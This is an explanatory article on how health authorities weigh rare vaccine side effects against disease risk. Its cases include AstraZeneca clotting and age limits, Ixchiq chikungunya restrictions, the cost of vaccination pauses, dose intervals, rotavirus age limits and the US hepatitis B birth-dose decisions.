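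| Age | Cases | Deaths | First doses | Deaths per million first doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 7 | | |
| 30–39 | 49 | 10 | | |
| 40–49 | 112 | 17 | | |
| *All 18–49* | *192* | *34* | *8.5 million* | *4.0* |
| 50–59 | 108 | 21 | | |
| 60–69 | 62 | 11 | | |
| 70–79 | 40 | 7 | | |
| 80 and over | 8 | 4 | | |
| *All 50 and over* | *218* | *43* | *16.4 million* | *2.6* |
| Unknown | 35 | 4 | | |
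| *Total* | *445* | *81* | *24.9 million* | *3.3* |

People in their fifties account for more deaths than any other age group, but the raw count is misleading because people over 50 received almost twice as many first doses as younger adults. Per million first doses, the MHRA counted 21.8 cases at ages 18 to 49 and 11.3 at 50 and over. The gap in death rates is smaller, and with only 34 and 43 deaths to compare, chance could just about explain it. The death rates in the table slightly overestimate the risk of death from a first dose, since six of the 81 deaths followed a second one.

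The risk from the vaccine roughly halved with age, while in the Italian data the risk of dying from COVID-19 was forty times as high for people in their fifties as for people in their twenties. Nearly all of the difference between the young and the old in these comparisons therefore comes from the disease. An authority that knew only the average risk of VITT would still have found the vaccine hardest to justify for the young.

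### Where the UK and Australia set their limits

The Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), which advises the UK's health departments, set its first age limit for the AstraZeneca vaccine in a statement on 7 April 2021, the day the Cambridge figures came out. It advised that healthy adults under 30 should preferably have a different vaccine, if one was available, but anyone under 30 could still choose AstraZeneca to be protected sooner. It thought the benefits "far outweigh" the risks for people aged 30 and over, though it called the estimates of risk by age highly uncertain.

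A month later, the MHRA's reports implied 19 clots per million doses for people in their twenties, 15 for those in their thirties and 12 for those in their forties, according to Sheila Bird, a Cambridge biostatistician quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to JCVI advice*. The April figures had been 11, 8 and at most 5. Bird attributed much of the rise to late reports of earlier cases. Infections had meanwhile fallen to about 0.6 per 10,000 people per day, according to the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021). Scaled to that infection rate, the April table gives about 0.8 admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their thirties, against 1.5 clots, and 1.7 admissions prevented per 100,000 people in their forties, against 1.2 clots. The age at which clots and prevented admissions balanced had risen from about 30 to about 40.

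The JCVI raised its age limit to 40 on 7 May. It did not publish a formula, but its *Use of the AstraZeneca COVID-19 (AZD1222) vaccine* (2021) made the advice conditional on few infections, a supply of other vaccines, and a vaccination programme that kept its speed. If any of these conditions got worse, people in their thirties should take whichever vaccine they could get. Adam Finn, a professor of paediatrics at Bristol, thought the AstraZeneca vaccine was clearly worth having in one's thirties, given the wave he expected later that year. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were better still because they had shown no sign of causing clots. The limit of 40 was therefore a preference between vaccines, and anyone who refused AstraZeneca and waited months for another vaccine would have misread it.

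Australia had very little virus in early 2021 and set higher age limits. In April it began to prefer Pfizer for people under 50. On 17 June the Australian Technical Advisory Group on Immunisation (ATAGI) raised the limit to 60 because the risk was higher, and the cases more severe, than it had previously estimated (ATAGI statement, 2021). But researchers who applied the Winton method to Australia found a clear benefit for people over 50 even with almost no virus in circulation, according to the University of Western Australia's *Benefits of AstraZeneca vaccine outweigh risks*. Western Health's *ATAGI Statement* reports that two of the first 60 Australians with clots had died. That is 3%, compared with 18% in the UK's final count.

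Then the more contagious Delta variant reached Sydney. In July, ATAGI asked adults under 60 who couldn't get Pfizer immediately to reconsider AstraZeneca. On 24 July it urged every adult in greater Sydney to "strongly consider" any available vaccine. Australian clot cases had meanwhile risen to 83, according to ATAGI's update of 14 July 2021, so the vaccine had not become safer. But infection had become more likely, and possibly more severe in young people, and Pfizer was still scarce.

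ATAGI gave this advice in response to the expected course of the outbreak. The infection rate at the time would not have justified it alone. By 11 July the outbreak had infected a total of about 10 in every 100,000 Sydney residents, half the number that the Winton Centre's low-exposure scenario assumes are infected in a single day.

### A vaccine that harmed older people

Age can also raise the risk from a vaccine. Ixchiq protects against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain and is most dangerous to older people. The vaccine contains a live, weakened form of the virus, which an ageing immune system may fail to control. US regulators licensed it for adults in November 2023, after a trial in which 3,082 people received it, only 346 of them aged 65 or over.

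In 2024 doctors reported six serious heart or neurological illnesses among Americans who had received the live attenuated chikungunya vaccine, all in men over 65. Hills, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance for adverse events following use of live attenuated chikungunya vaccine*, estimated the rate in that age group at 82 per 100,000 doses, with a range from 30 to 180. Five of the six men were hospitalized, a rate of 68 per 100,000 doses. Both the disease and the vaccine are more dangerous to older people, so age alone does not determine who should be vaccinated.

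The chance of infection matters more than age. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 infected people over 65 needs hospital treatment and that the vaccine prevents all of these cases. At 68 vaccine-caused hospital admissions per 100,000 recipients, the vaccine causes as many admissions as it prevents when 3.4% of recipients would otherwise have been infected. Among 100,000 tourists over 65 with a one in 1,000 chance of infection, it would cause 68 admissions and prevent 2. Among 100,000 people of the same age in an outbreak that infects a fifth of the population, it would cause 68 and prevent 400.

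The authorities nonetheless restricted the vaccine by age first. In April 2025 France stopped recommending it to people over 65 on Réunion, a French island with a large outbreak, after three serious cases there, one of them fatal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) paused its use in people aged 65 and over on 7 May, and the US authorities paused it in people aged 60 and over two days later. By then, 17 serious cases and two deaths had been reported worldwide, in people aged 62 to 89.

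Both regulators ended their pauses that summer but then made different decisions. The EMA lifted its age restriction in July but limited the vaccine to people at significant risk of chikungunya (*Ixchiq*, 2025). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lifted its pause on 6 August, then suspended the licence on 22 August. By then it had reports of 21 hospital admissions and three deaths, and it attributed one death, from inflammation of the brain, directly to the vaccine virus. The FDA's announcement (2025) adds that trials had yet to confirm the vaccine's benefit and that the risks outweighed it "under most plausible scenarios". Three of the four latest cases were in people aged 70 to 82 and the other was in a person of 55 (CIDRAP, *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*), which suggests that a limit at 60 would not have excluded everyone at risk.

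Valneva, the manufacturer, stopped trying to sell Ixchiq in the US in January 2026 (ContagionLive, 2026), and the FDA lists a letter of 29 January revoking the vaccine's licence at the company's request. Americans can still get Vimkunya, which contains no live virus and was the only other licensed chikungunya vaccine when the FDA suspended Ixchiq (Pharmaceutical Technology, *FDA bans Ixchiq in the US, sending Valneva shares plummeting*, 2025). Ixchiq remains on the market in Europe, but in June 2026 the EMA's *Summary of opinion (post authorisation)* (2026) recommended restricting it to people aged 12 and over at high risk of catching chikungunya, a limit based mainly on exposure.

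### How finely the data can divide people

Although age and exposure matter this much, dividing the data further, by sex, illness or five-year age band, can mislead, as early data on VITT show. Of the first 79 UK cases, 51 were in women, and a regulator might have concluded that women were at nearly twice the risk. But more women than men had received the vaccine, partly because many health workers are women. By November 2022 the count was 221 women and 219 men.

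The MHRA's *Annex One* (2021) shows in its weekly tables that recorded deaths at ages 18 to 29 fell from nine to seven between 7 and 14 July 2021, presumably because the agency reclassified some reports. The final total was also seven. The MHRA's summary doesn't give the number of doses for that age group alone, but dividing the 24 cases reported by 28 April by the Winton Centre's rate of 19 per million suggests about 1.3 million doses, and so roughly 5 or 6 deaths per million. Because the numbers are so small, chance alone would allow a rate anywhere from about 2 to 11 per million.

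The Winton Centre dealt with small numbers by fitting one smooth curve through all the age bands, assuming that the risk changes by the same percentage with each year of age. This gives steadier figures, but the estimate for 25-year-olds depends partly on cases in 55-year-olds. Bird complained that the MHRA had released neither the counts nor the ranges behind the curve, so outsiders could not tell whether 19 per million in the twenties really differed from 15 in the thirties.

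Deaths from the disease are usually numerous enough to divide into narrower age bands than deaths from the side effect. The Italian COVID-19 death rate for people in their fifties, for example, has a range of only 53 to 58 per 100,000 per year. A sensible compromise is to use narrow age bands for the disease and broad ones for the side effect, then check whether the worst plausible vaccine risk would change the decision. Over the eight months in the Italian analysis, the vaccine would have prevented about 49 deaths per million people aged 30 to 49, far more than the 11 per million that VITT might have caused at worst. For people in their twenties, it would have prevented about 7 per million, which is within the range of 2 to 11 for VITT deaths, so only finer data could settle the question.

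It also helps to have a reason to expect a difference between groups. All six American chikungunya vaccine cases were in men, which would have a 1 in 64 chance of happening if men and women had received equal numbers of doses and faced equal risks. Regulators still restricted the vaccine by age but not by sex. For age, they had a biological explanation and a second set of consistent cases, from Réunion and elsewhere.

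### Deaths or years of life

These vaccine comparisons all count a death at 25 and a death at 85 equally. The other method, which Bernoulli used for inoculation, is to count years of life. In the UK a person of 25 can expect roughly 57 more years, a person of 65 about 20, and a person of 85 about 6.

Within a narrow age band, counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes almost no difference, because the people the vaccine kills and the people it saves are the same age, so the years lost per death are nearly equal. A ratio of 0.70 stays close to 0.70. Prior illness does shift the comparison against the vaccine, because many people who die of COVID-19 were already ill and had fewer years ahead of them than others their age, while the JCVI knew of no risk factor for VITT, whose victims probably had a normal life expectancy.

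Counting years of life lost instead of deaths strengthens the case for an age limit when a single rule would otherwise cover everyone. Adults under 50 received about a third of the UK's first doses of AstraZeneca, but they accounted for 44% of the VITT deaths for which the MHRA knew the age and about 62% of the years of life lost. If a programme caused one death at 25 and prevented two at 85, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, but 57 years of life would be lost and only 12 gained.

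Counting life-years instead of deaths would not have changed who should be vaccinated first. An infected person over 80 was about 28 times as likely to die as one in their late fifties and had perhaps a quarter as many years left to live, so preventing an infection in the older person still saved about seven times as many years of life.

Whether to count deaths or life-years is a question of values. Supporters of life-years argue that someone who dies at 25 has lost far more than someone who dies at 85. Opponents reply that each person has only one life to lose, and that counting life-years also gives less weight to the death of a disabled or chronically ill person if their condition shortens life. An authority can often avoid the argument by calculating both and finding that they lead to the same decision. They are most likely to lead to different decisions when a policy harms the young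 to protect the old.

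## What a delay costs

The comparisons by age set vaccination against months without it. A pause usually keeps people waiting for days or weeks, after which they receive the same vaccine or a different one. The sum for a pause is the same as before, with the length of the wait as the period at risk:

*Deaths caused by a delay* = people delayed × weekly death rate per person × effectiveness × weeks of delay

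In early March 2021, people aged 55 to 59 were dying with COVID-19 at a rate of 13.2 per million per week, based on the 53 deaths used earlier and the 4,029,043 residents of that age on the *England and Wales* page of Census Data UK. UK guidance for doctors, *Information for healthcare professionals on blood clotting following COVID-19 vaccination* (2022), says a single AstraZeneca dose is 80% effective against admission to hospital. If protection against death was about the same, each week of delay led to 10.5 more deaths per million people. If everyone of that age had waited one extra week, about 42 more of them would have died.

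### How many people a pause delays

A pause can delay more people than those who miss a dose during it. Suppose a programme gives 700,000 first doses a week to people with the death rate above and has 20 weeks left to run. During a one-week pause, 700,000 people miss their dose. If clinics then resume at the old pace, everyone behind them in the queue is also a week late, so the pause delays 14 million people and leads to about 147 more deaths.

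If clinics use the doses that piled up to work at double pace for a week after the pause, they clear the backlog. About 1.4 million people then wait an average of half a week longer, and the expected deaths from the delay fall to about 7. With catch-up like this, a two-week pause causes four times as many expected deaths as a one-week pause, because twice as many people wait twice as long.

### The break-even delay

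Someone who waits for a vaccine without the side effect avoids the per-dose risk, but runs an extra risk from the disease every week. The two are equal after the break-even delay:

*Break-even delay* = per-dose risk of death ÷ (effectiveness × weekly death rate)

The UK's final count implies about 2.6 deaths from VITT per million first doses at age 50 and over. For people in their late fifties, each week of delay meant an expected 10.5 deaths per million, so waiting for a safer vaccine was worthwhile only if it took less than a quarter of a week, or under two days. Waiting would have looked even less worthwhile at the time, because slides for the Commission on Human Medicines, which advises the MHRA, list 23 deaths in 20.2 million first doses up to 31 March 2021. That is 1.1 per million, which gives a break-even delay of about 18 hours. At 8 per million, the highest of the early estimates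 for VITT, the break-even delay is a little over five days.

These break-even delays are too short, mainly because the epidemic was shrinking. Deaths involving COVID-19 at all ages fell by 27.8% in the week of the 53 deaths, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Deaths registered weekly in England and Wales, provisional* (2021). A dose takes about two weeks to protect, and deaths occur weeks after infection, so a pause in March caused deaths in April, when fewer people were dying. The 53 also include everyone whose death certificate mentioned COVID-19, and doctors recorded it as the underlying cause in only 80% of such deaths across all ages. If the death rate had kept falling by 27.8% a week for three more weeks, and we count only 80% of the deaths, about 4 per million would have been dying each week. The break-even delay is then nearly six days.

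The people still waiting were also healthier than average, because the UK had offered vaccines earlier to people with serious illnesses. If their risk was a third of the average for their age, and deaths kept falling at the same speed, the break-even delay would have been between three and four weeks. If their risk was a fifth of the average, there would have been no break-even delay, because the epidemic would have faded before it killed as many of them as the vaccine would have. The division above can't show this because it assumes a constant death rate.

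The estimate also makes waiting look safer than it is, because it leaves out the people whom an unvaccinated person infects, nonfatal illness, and any new wave. It does not account for people who were already immune.

### Deaths postponed and deaths avoided

The break-even delay applies only to people who end up with a safer vaccine. If an authority resumes the same vaccine, the pause only postpones the side-effect deaths, as the month's wait did in the first invented example. If all 4 million people in their late fifties had waited a week and then had the AstraZeneca vaccine, about 10 of them would have died of VITT, the same number as without the pause, and about 42 more would have died of COVID-19. This kind of pause has no break-even point, because it adds COVID-19 deaths from the first day and prevents no VITT deaths.

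A pause avoids side-effect deaths when people switch to another vaccine. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) reports that most European countries that paused in March 2021 resumed after about a week, but Denmark and Norway never resumed and moved to other vaccines. If only some people switch, the break-even delay shrinks in proportion. For example, if half of those delayed later receive the original vaccine, a break-even delay of just under two days falls to less than a day.

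A pause can also save lives if doctors or regulators learn something during it that changes what they do afterwards. VITT killed over 40% of the first patients, but a far smaller share once doctors knew how to treat it. The MHRA's *Coronavirus Vaccines* (2021) gives 11.0 cases per million first doses at age 50 and over, and 17% of all cases were fatal. At that rate, about 1.9 people per million would die, compared with 4.4 if 40% of cases were fatal. The difference of 2.5 deaths per million is almost as large as the whole risk in the final count.

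A pause accounts for little of that saving, though, because a regulator can warn doctors on the day it sees the first cases and let clinics carry on vaccinating. The pause helps only people who would otherwise have been injected before the warning took effect. Similarly, while an investigation works out which groups are at risk, a pause protects only people who would otherwise have been vaccinated before the investigation ended. Whether the European pause of March 2021 was justified also depends on how bad the authorities feared the side effect might turn out to be.

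### Pugh and colleagues' four factors

Pugh and colleagues propose four factors for measuring the harm a suspension does: how many people's vaccinations it will delay, how likely those people are to die if infected, how common the virus is at the time, and how many people have had one dose and are waiting for another.

The formula includes the number of people delayed, which depends on the supply of other vaccines and on public confidence, since some people may refuse the vaccine after a suspension. The weekly death rate depends on the risk of dying if infected and the prevalence of the virus, both of which vary enormously. Infection is far deadlier in old age, and prevalence in Europe ranged from 15 to 1,521 per 100,000 people at the time of the suspensions, with about 370 in England. The table scales the English break-even delay for people in their late fifties to other ages and prevalences,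 keeping the vaccine's risk at 2.6 deaths per million.

| Age | 15 infected per 100,000 | 370 infected per 100,000 | 1,521 infected per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59 | 6 weeks | 1.7 days | 10 hours |
| 70–74 | 7.5 days | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 80 and over | 1.5 days | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes |

The European figures probably come from reported cases and the English one from random testing, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The table is also based on the assumption that the death rate is proportional to current infections. Even so, a country with almost no virus could justify asking people in their fifties to wait a month for another vaccine, but a badly hit country could not have justified asking the same of people over 80.

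A suspension can leave people who are between doses with only partial protection, so their number matters. France told people who had received one AstraZeneca dose to have a different vaccine for their second, although the World Health Organization noted that there were no direct data on mixing them. The side effect was much rarer after a second dose. The MHRA counted six deaths in 24.1 million second doses, or 0.25 per million, though it warned that it had followed these people for less time. If a second dose raises protection against death from 80% to 90%, it would prevent 1.3 deaths per million each week at the March death rate, and the break-even delay would be a little over a day. The second dose adds less protection than the first but carries much less risk, so the two break-even delays are similar.

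### A model of the pause in France and Italy

The simple formula counts only deaths among people whose vaccination is delayed. *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (Faranda, Alberti and colleagues, 2021) uses an epidemic model that also counts deaths among the people they infect. The model divides a country into people who can still catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those infectious, and those recovered or immune, and moves people between these groups day by day. Vaccination moves 100,000 people a day, with 59% efficacy, directly from the first group to the last. Deaths each day are 1.5% of the people infectious that day.

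The team started from the situation on 15 March 2021 and ran the model for 500 days, long enough to vaccinate everyone still susceptible at the modelled pace. They ran it 1,000 times with vaccination and 1,000 times without, letting the inputs fluctuate randomly, and compared the average number of deaths.

| Length of the interruption | Extra COVID-19 deaths, Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths, France |
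|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 ± 50 | 130 ± 20 |
| 7 days | 790 ± 90 | 160 ± 30 |
| 14 days | 1,700 ± 500 | 430 ± 70 |
| 500 days (vaccination stops entirely) | 9,000 ± 3,000 | 1,200 ± 400 |

They compared these with an upper bound on deaths from clots. European doctors had reported a few dozen cases among 5 million recipients, or about 6 per million. If the vaccine caused every case and every patient died, vaccinating 50 million people would cause about 300 deaths.

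Italy loses over seven times as many people as France from a complete stop, mainly because of transmission. Faranda and colleagues assumed that each infected person would infect 1.16 others in Italy and 1.02 in France if nobody were immune. Allowing for people already immune, the figures are about 0.95 and 0.82, so both epidemics shrink, but Italy's shrinks slowly. One extra infection there starts a chain of about 19 infections in total, compared with five or six in France, if nothing else changes. A person who goes unvaccinated for a week in a slowly shrinking epidemic therefore endangers many people besides themselves.

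The same chains of infection limit how many deaths a catch-up can prevent. When the team doubled the vaccination rate after the pause, for as many days as the pause had lasted, the extra deaths fell by only about half. The simple formula would predict a far larger reduction, as in the invented programme above, because it leaves out infections that began during the pause and kept spreading after the backlog was cleared.

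The University of Reading, where one of the researchers works, publicised the results in *Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine delays could cause thousands of additional deaths* (2021). It compared the 260 deaths that a three-day pause in Italy would cause with the similar number, 280, that clots would cause in the worst case. The model's figures make a much stronger case against a short pause than this comparison suggests, because the 280 clot deaths come from vaccinating most of the country. A three-day pause postpones only 300,000 injections, which would cause at most two clot deaths, and it doesn't prevent even those if the country then resumes the same vaccine.

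### Weak points in the model

The model's death rate is too high for most of the people it covers. In the model, 1.5% of infectious people die each day and people stay infectious for 2.7 days on average, so about 4% of everyone infected dies. Pugh and colleagues give 0.3% for people in their late fifties. For a given number of infections, the extra deaths rise in proportion to this rate. Because the model uses a single rate for all ages, it also gives the same number of deaths for a pause that delays teachers as for one that delays care-home residents. The 59% efficacy, however, leads the model to underestimate deaths from a delay, because it measures protection after one dose in trials, and the vaccine prevented severe illness better than that.

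Faranda and colleagues based their clot calculation on the wrong illness, deep vein thrombosis, an ordinary clot that usually forms in the leg and affects about 1,800 people per million in France each year. The vaccine caused VITT, which is far rarer and far more often fatal. At the UK's final rate of 3.3 deaths per million first doses, 50 million recipients would suffer about 165 deaths. Their estimate of 300 still exceeded this because they had assumed that every patient would die. The early estimates of 4 to 8 per million would give 200 to 400 deaths, so 300 was not a safe upper bound when they published it. Their more realistic scenario, with 5% of patients dying, gave 15 deaths, about a tenth of what the UK rate implies.

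The model's most important simplification was to treat AstraZeneca as the only vaccine, so pausing it stopped all vaccination. In fact, France and Italy were also using the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. The 9,000 and 1,200 figures are estimates of the extra deaths from having no vaccine at all.

### When other vaccines are available

Tran Kiem, Andronico and colleagues (2021), in *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria* (the AstraZeneca vaccine's brand name), modelled vaccination in France, assuming a daily supply from 8 May 2021 of 500,000 doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines combined and 100,000 each of AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson. Dropping AstraZeneca would remove a seventh of this supply. It would delay reaching the coverage target by only a few days for people aged 55 and over, and by up to 20 days for younger adults.

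Avoiding those few days of delay by using AstraZeneca in people aged 55 and over would prevent 355 COVID-19 deaths in that age group by 1 September and cause three deaths from VITT. Older people benefit partly because giving them AstraZeneca frees other vaccines for younger adults, who spread much of the infection and would otherwise wait longer. Withdrawing a vaccine can therefore harm people much later in the queue who would never have received that vaccine.

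But among people aged 18 to 29, offering AstraZeneca to all adults would prevent four COVID-19 deaths and cause 12 deaths from VITT.

The figure of 355 depends on the assumption that the unused AstraZeneca doses could not be replaced. Tran Kiem and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit would be much smaller if France could deliver more of the other vaccines instead. People were also turning away from the vaccine, and France gave only 30,000 to 50,000 doses a day that May and June, at most half the number assumed. This result and Faranda's model suggest that the harm from a long suspension depends above all on whether enough of the other vaccines can be delivered and given to replace the missing doses.

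Vaccination rates after the real pause support the idea that a short pause can do limited damage. Jain and Lorgelly compared 19 European countries that paused AstraZeneca with nine that did not. In the following weeks, the share of adults with at least one dose of any vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference well within what chance could produce. AstraZeneca accounted for a small part of all vaccinations in these countries, so there were fewer missed doses to make up. But the reported significance level implies a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way, so the pause could have put off a sizeable number of people without the study detecting it.

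### Delaying second doses to give more first doses

A delay can also save lives if it lets someone else have the dose. In early 2021, most COVID-19 vaccines required two doses, which trials had usually tested three or four weeks apart. Supplies were short, so postponing second doses let more people get a first one without leaving any doses unused.

The gain depends on how much protection each dose adds. If one dose prevents 80% of deaths and two prevent 90%, a first dose prevents eight times as many deaths as a second dose given to someone at the same risk. In general, among people at equal risk, a first dose prevents more deaths than a second if it provides more than half of the full protection. Differences in risk can reverse this. An infected person over 80 has an 8.3% chance of dying, and an infected person in their late fifties has a 0.3% chance. A second dose cuts the older person's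 risk of dying if infected by 0.83 percentage points, while a first dose cuts the younger person's by 0.24. If both are equally likely to catch the virus, the older person should get a second dose before the younger person gets a first.

The JCVI advised the UK early on to leave 12 weeks between doses. *The impacts of SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dose separation and targeting* concludes, from models fitted to English epidemic data, that the 12-week interval led to fewer hospital admissions and deaths than a 3-week interval would have. The advantage was larger when the models included the weaker protection from doses given three weeks apart.

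Liu, Pearson and colleagues (2022), in *Dosing interval strategies for two-dose COVID-19 vaccination*, modelled 13 middle-income European countries where vaccine deliveries were much slower. They assumed that only 20% of the population would have had a first dose by the end of 2021, and counted COVID-19 deaths from March 2021 to December 2022. One of the best strategies was to give everyone over 60 a first dose, then a second, before vaccinating younger adults. With this strategy, second doses came about six months after the first on average. A fixed four-week interval led to 10.1% more deaths, with a range of 4.3% to 19.0% across the countries.

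That result depends on how long one dose protects. Liu and colleagues assumed that protection from the first dose lasted 360 days on average. When they cut this to 120 days, the best interval fell to between 8 and 20 weeks, and at 60 or 90 days it was as short as 8 weeks in some countries. They also assumed that protection after the second dose never faded and that governments would not respond to a surge with new restrictions.

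Giving more first doses also exposes more people to VITT, since most cases follow the first dose. Liu and colleagues used the UK's clot rates to weigh this against the COVID-19 deaths prevented. In 178 of 182 comparisons with the four-week interval, the extra lives saved outnumbered the extra deaths from clots. The ratio of lives saved to clot deaths was highest at intervals of 8 to 12 weeks, although longer intervals saved more lives from COVID-19. The policy with the highest ratio may not save the most lives overall. For example, a policy that prevents 100 deaths and causes one has a ratio of 100, while a policy that prevents 1,000 and causes 20 has a ratio of 50 but saves 881 more people on balance.

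*Deviation from the recommended schedule* explains that governments took a risk when they lengthened the interval between doses, because they had no evidence on how a programme with longer intervals would perform. They expected that partly protecting many people would work better than fully protecting a few. Later modelling mostly supports them. *Learning from the COVID-19 pandemic*, a review of vaccine models, describes an American model in which waiting at least nine weeks between doses would have reduced hospital admissions and deaths with either the Pfizer or the Moderna vaccine. The wait might have increased infections among people given Pfizer if few people were already immune and protection from one dose faded.

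*Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* compares intervals of 21 and 42 days between doses in three models of the epidemic in the Czech Republic, which had vaccine shortages in spring 2021. The longer interval prevented more deaths when the epidemic was severe, supplies were low and the vaccine worked mainly by preventing severe illness. The 21-day interval was better when the epidemic was mild, supplies were plentiful and the vaccine worked mainly by preventing infection. When doses are plentiful, postponing second doses gives nobody an earlier first dose, and the people who wait go without the extra protection in the meantime.

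## When a safety limit means some people are never protected

The calculation for a pause assumes that everyone who waits eventually gets the vaccine, but often some don't. A baby born in hospital can have an injection before going home. If it is postponed for two months, a parent has to make an appointment and keep it. Some parents forget, and some take the postponement as a sign that the vaccine never mattered much. Other rules set an age after which nobody may start the vaccine, which excludes anyone who arrives late. People who are never vaccinated stay at risk for as long as the disease could kill them, not just for the length of the wait.

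*Deaths caused by a postponement* = deaths during the wait + people who never return × risk of death over the rest of the period at risk × effectiveness

Suppose a disease kills one in every million unprotected children each month until they turn five, and a fully effective vaccine is available at birth. Postponing the vaccine by two months leads to 2 deaths per million children. If 5% of the children never come back for it, those 50,000 stay unprotected for the other 58 months, and about 3 more die. In this example, dropping out causes more deaths than the two-month delay whenever more than about 3.4% of children never come back.

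### Rotavirus vaccine and its age limits

Rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, killed about 453,000 children under five in 2008. The first vaccine against it in the United States, RotaShield, came off the market in 1999 because it could cause intussusception, in which one stretch of bowel slides inside the next and blocks it. In rich countries fewer than 1% of children with intussusception die, but a child who reaches hospital late is in much more danger.

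Two newer vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, went through trials of over 60,000 infants each to rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's. The trials found no such risk, though later monitoring suggested one or two extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in some countries. The World Health Organization recommended the vaccines for Europe and the Americas in 2006 and for all children in 2009. The 2009 advice set age limits of under 15 weeks for the first dose and 32 weeks for the last.

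Patel, Clark and colleagues (2012), in *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination*, explain the reasoning behind the age limits. Intussusception rarely occurs naturally before three months of age, and the background rate rises tenfold between three and six months. If the vaccine multiplies the background rate by the same factor at every age, an older infant runs a larger extra risk from the same dose. After RotaShield's withdrawal, researchers debated whether giving it only to infants under three months would have kept it on the market.

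About 53 infants in 100,000 develop intussusception in their first year, or about one per 100,000 each week. Patel and colleagues pooled studies from several countries and found that a first dose of rotavirus vaccine multiplied the rate by 5.5 for a week, which adds about 4.6 cases per 100,000. They assumed that a quarter of cases in Africa and the poorer parts of Asia were fatal. At that fatality rate, a first dose given at an age of average background risk would kill about 12 infants per million, more than even the early estimates for VITT. But in the countries they studied, which had 123.6 million births a year, rotavirus was killing about 3,700 of every million children before the age of five.

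The limits exclude few infants in the United States, where 93% of infants who get the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine (DTP) have their first dose by 15 weeks. In poorer countries, many children first reach a clinic later. Lifting the limits would have let clinics give rotavirus vaccine to another 18% to 25% of the children who received DTP, depending on the region.

### What removing the limits would do

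Patel and his co-authors modelled 158 low- and middle-income countries, which accounted for 99.9% of rotavirus deaths. They assumed that clinics would give rotavirus vaccine at the same visits as DTP, and took the timing of those visits mainly from household surveys in 48 countries. With the limits, a child whose first visit came after 14 weeks got no rotavirus vaccine, while without them a child could have it at any visit up to the age of three.

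To estimate the deaths prevented, the researchers multiplied the rotavirus deaths at each week of age by the share of children vaccinated and by the vaccine's efficacy. The full course was 97% effective against the most severe illness in the countries with the lowest child mortality. In Africa and the poorer parts of Asia, it was 67% effective in the first year of life and 34% after that. To estimate the deaths caused, they multiplied the number of infants vaccinated at each age by the extra risk of intussusception in the week after the first and second doses, and by the share of cases that are fatal.

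| Schedule | Rotavirus deaths prevented each year | Intussusception deaths caused each year |
|---|---|---|
| With the age limits | 155,800 | 253 |
| Without the age limits | 203,000 | 547 |
| Difference | 47,200 | 294 |

The limits more than halve deaths from intussusception, as intended, but they also lead to 47,200 more deaths from rotavirus. The team ran the model 2,000 times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges. In the median run, removing the limits prevented 154 deaths for each death it caused, and in 90% of the runs the ratio was between 55 and 318.

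They then tried less favourable assumptions. Doubling the vaccine's relative risk for infants who start late raised the extra intussusception deaths from 294 to 603. Using the lowest plausible efficacy cut the rotavirus deaths prevented to 20,400. For both changes at once, plus 20% more intussusception cases and a 20% higher fatality rate, the paper's table gives 14,400 deaths prevented and 703 caused, but its text gives 20,400 and 868. The figures in the text are probably right, because low efficacy alone gives 20,400 and multiplying 603 by 1.2 twice gives 868. With either pair, removing the limits prevents at least 20 deaths for each one it causes.

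Several of the model's main assumptions counted against the vaccine. It left out protection for unvaccinated children, applied a risk after the first dose everywhere although studies in Brazil and the United States had not found one, and used fatality rates for the side effect about twice as high as published ones. Two other assumptions may have favored the vaccine. The children most likely to die of rotavirus may be the ones clinics never reach at any age, and the age limits might push parents to bring their babies on time, which would help with every other vaccine too. Nobody knew whether the limits had that effect, and Patel and his co-authors doubted that a rule about one vaccine would do much, since families are late for many reasons.

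The WHO's expert group on immunisation reviewed this evidence in April 2012 and stopped recommending the limits universally. It still encouraged vaccination on time, but supported dropping the limits where the deaths prevented would outweigh the risk. It left the decision to each country.

### The 1999 postponement of hepatitis B vaccine

In the year RotaShield came off the market, US health authorities also postponed another infant vaccine, the one against hepatitis B. Hepatitis B is a viral liver infection that spreads through blood and other body fluids, and a mother can give it to her baby during birth. According to CIDRAP's *End of universal birth-dose hep B vaccination will drive up infections*, about 90% of infected newborns develop a chronic infection, and 25% die early of cirrhosis or liver cancer. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had recommended a first dose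 at birth since 1991.

In 1999, the American Academy of Pediatrics and the US Public Health Service advised postponing the birth dose of hepatitis B vaccine because of concern about thimerosal, a preservative containing mercury. Later research found no evidence that the amounts in vaccines did harm. The advice applied only to babies whose mothers had tested negative for the virus. Babies of untested mothers were still supposed to get the dose, but their coverage fell from 53% to 7%, according to the review *Hepatitis B Virus*.

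A hospital that vaccinates every newborn needs no information about the mother. If the dose depends on her test result, staff have to find the result, read it correctly and act on it before the family goes home. When nobody can find the result, it is easier to do nothing. Grace Lee, a Stanford paediatrician, said of a newer policy in 2026, "With enough friction, it becomes easier to not vaccinate than to vaccinate."

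### The vote of December 2025

That policy came from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had replaced all 17 of its members in June 2025. On 5 December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to recommend that, when the mother has tested negative, parents decide with a doctor or nurse whether and when to vaccinate the baby. It suggested that babies who skip the birth dose wait until they are at least two months old. It still recommended vaccinating babies of infected or untested mothers at birth. The CDC adopted the change on 16 December, according to AJMC (2026).

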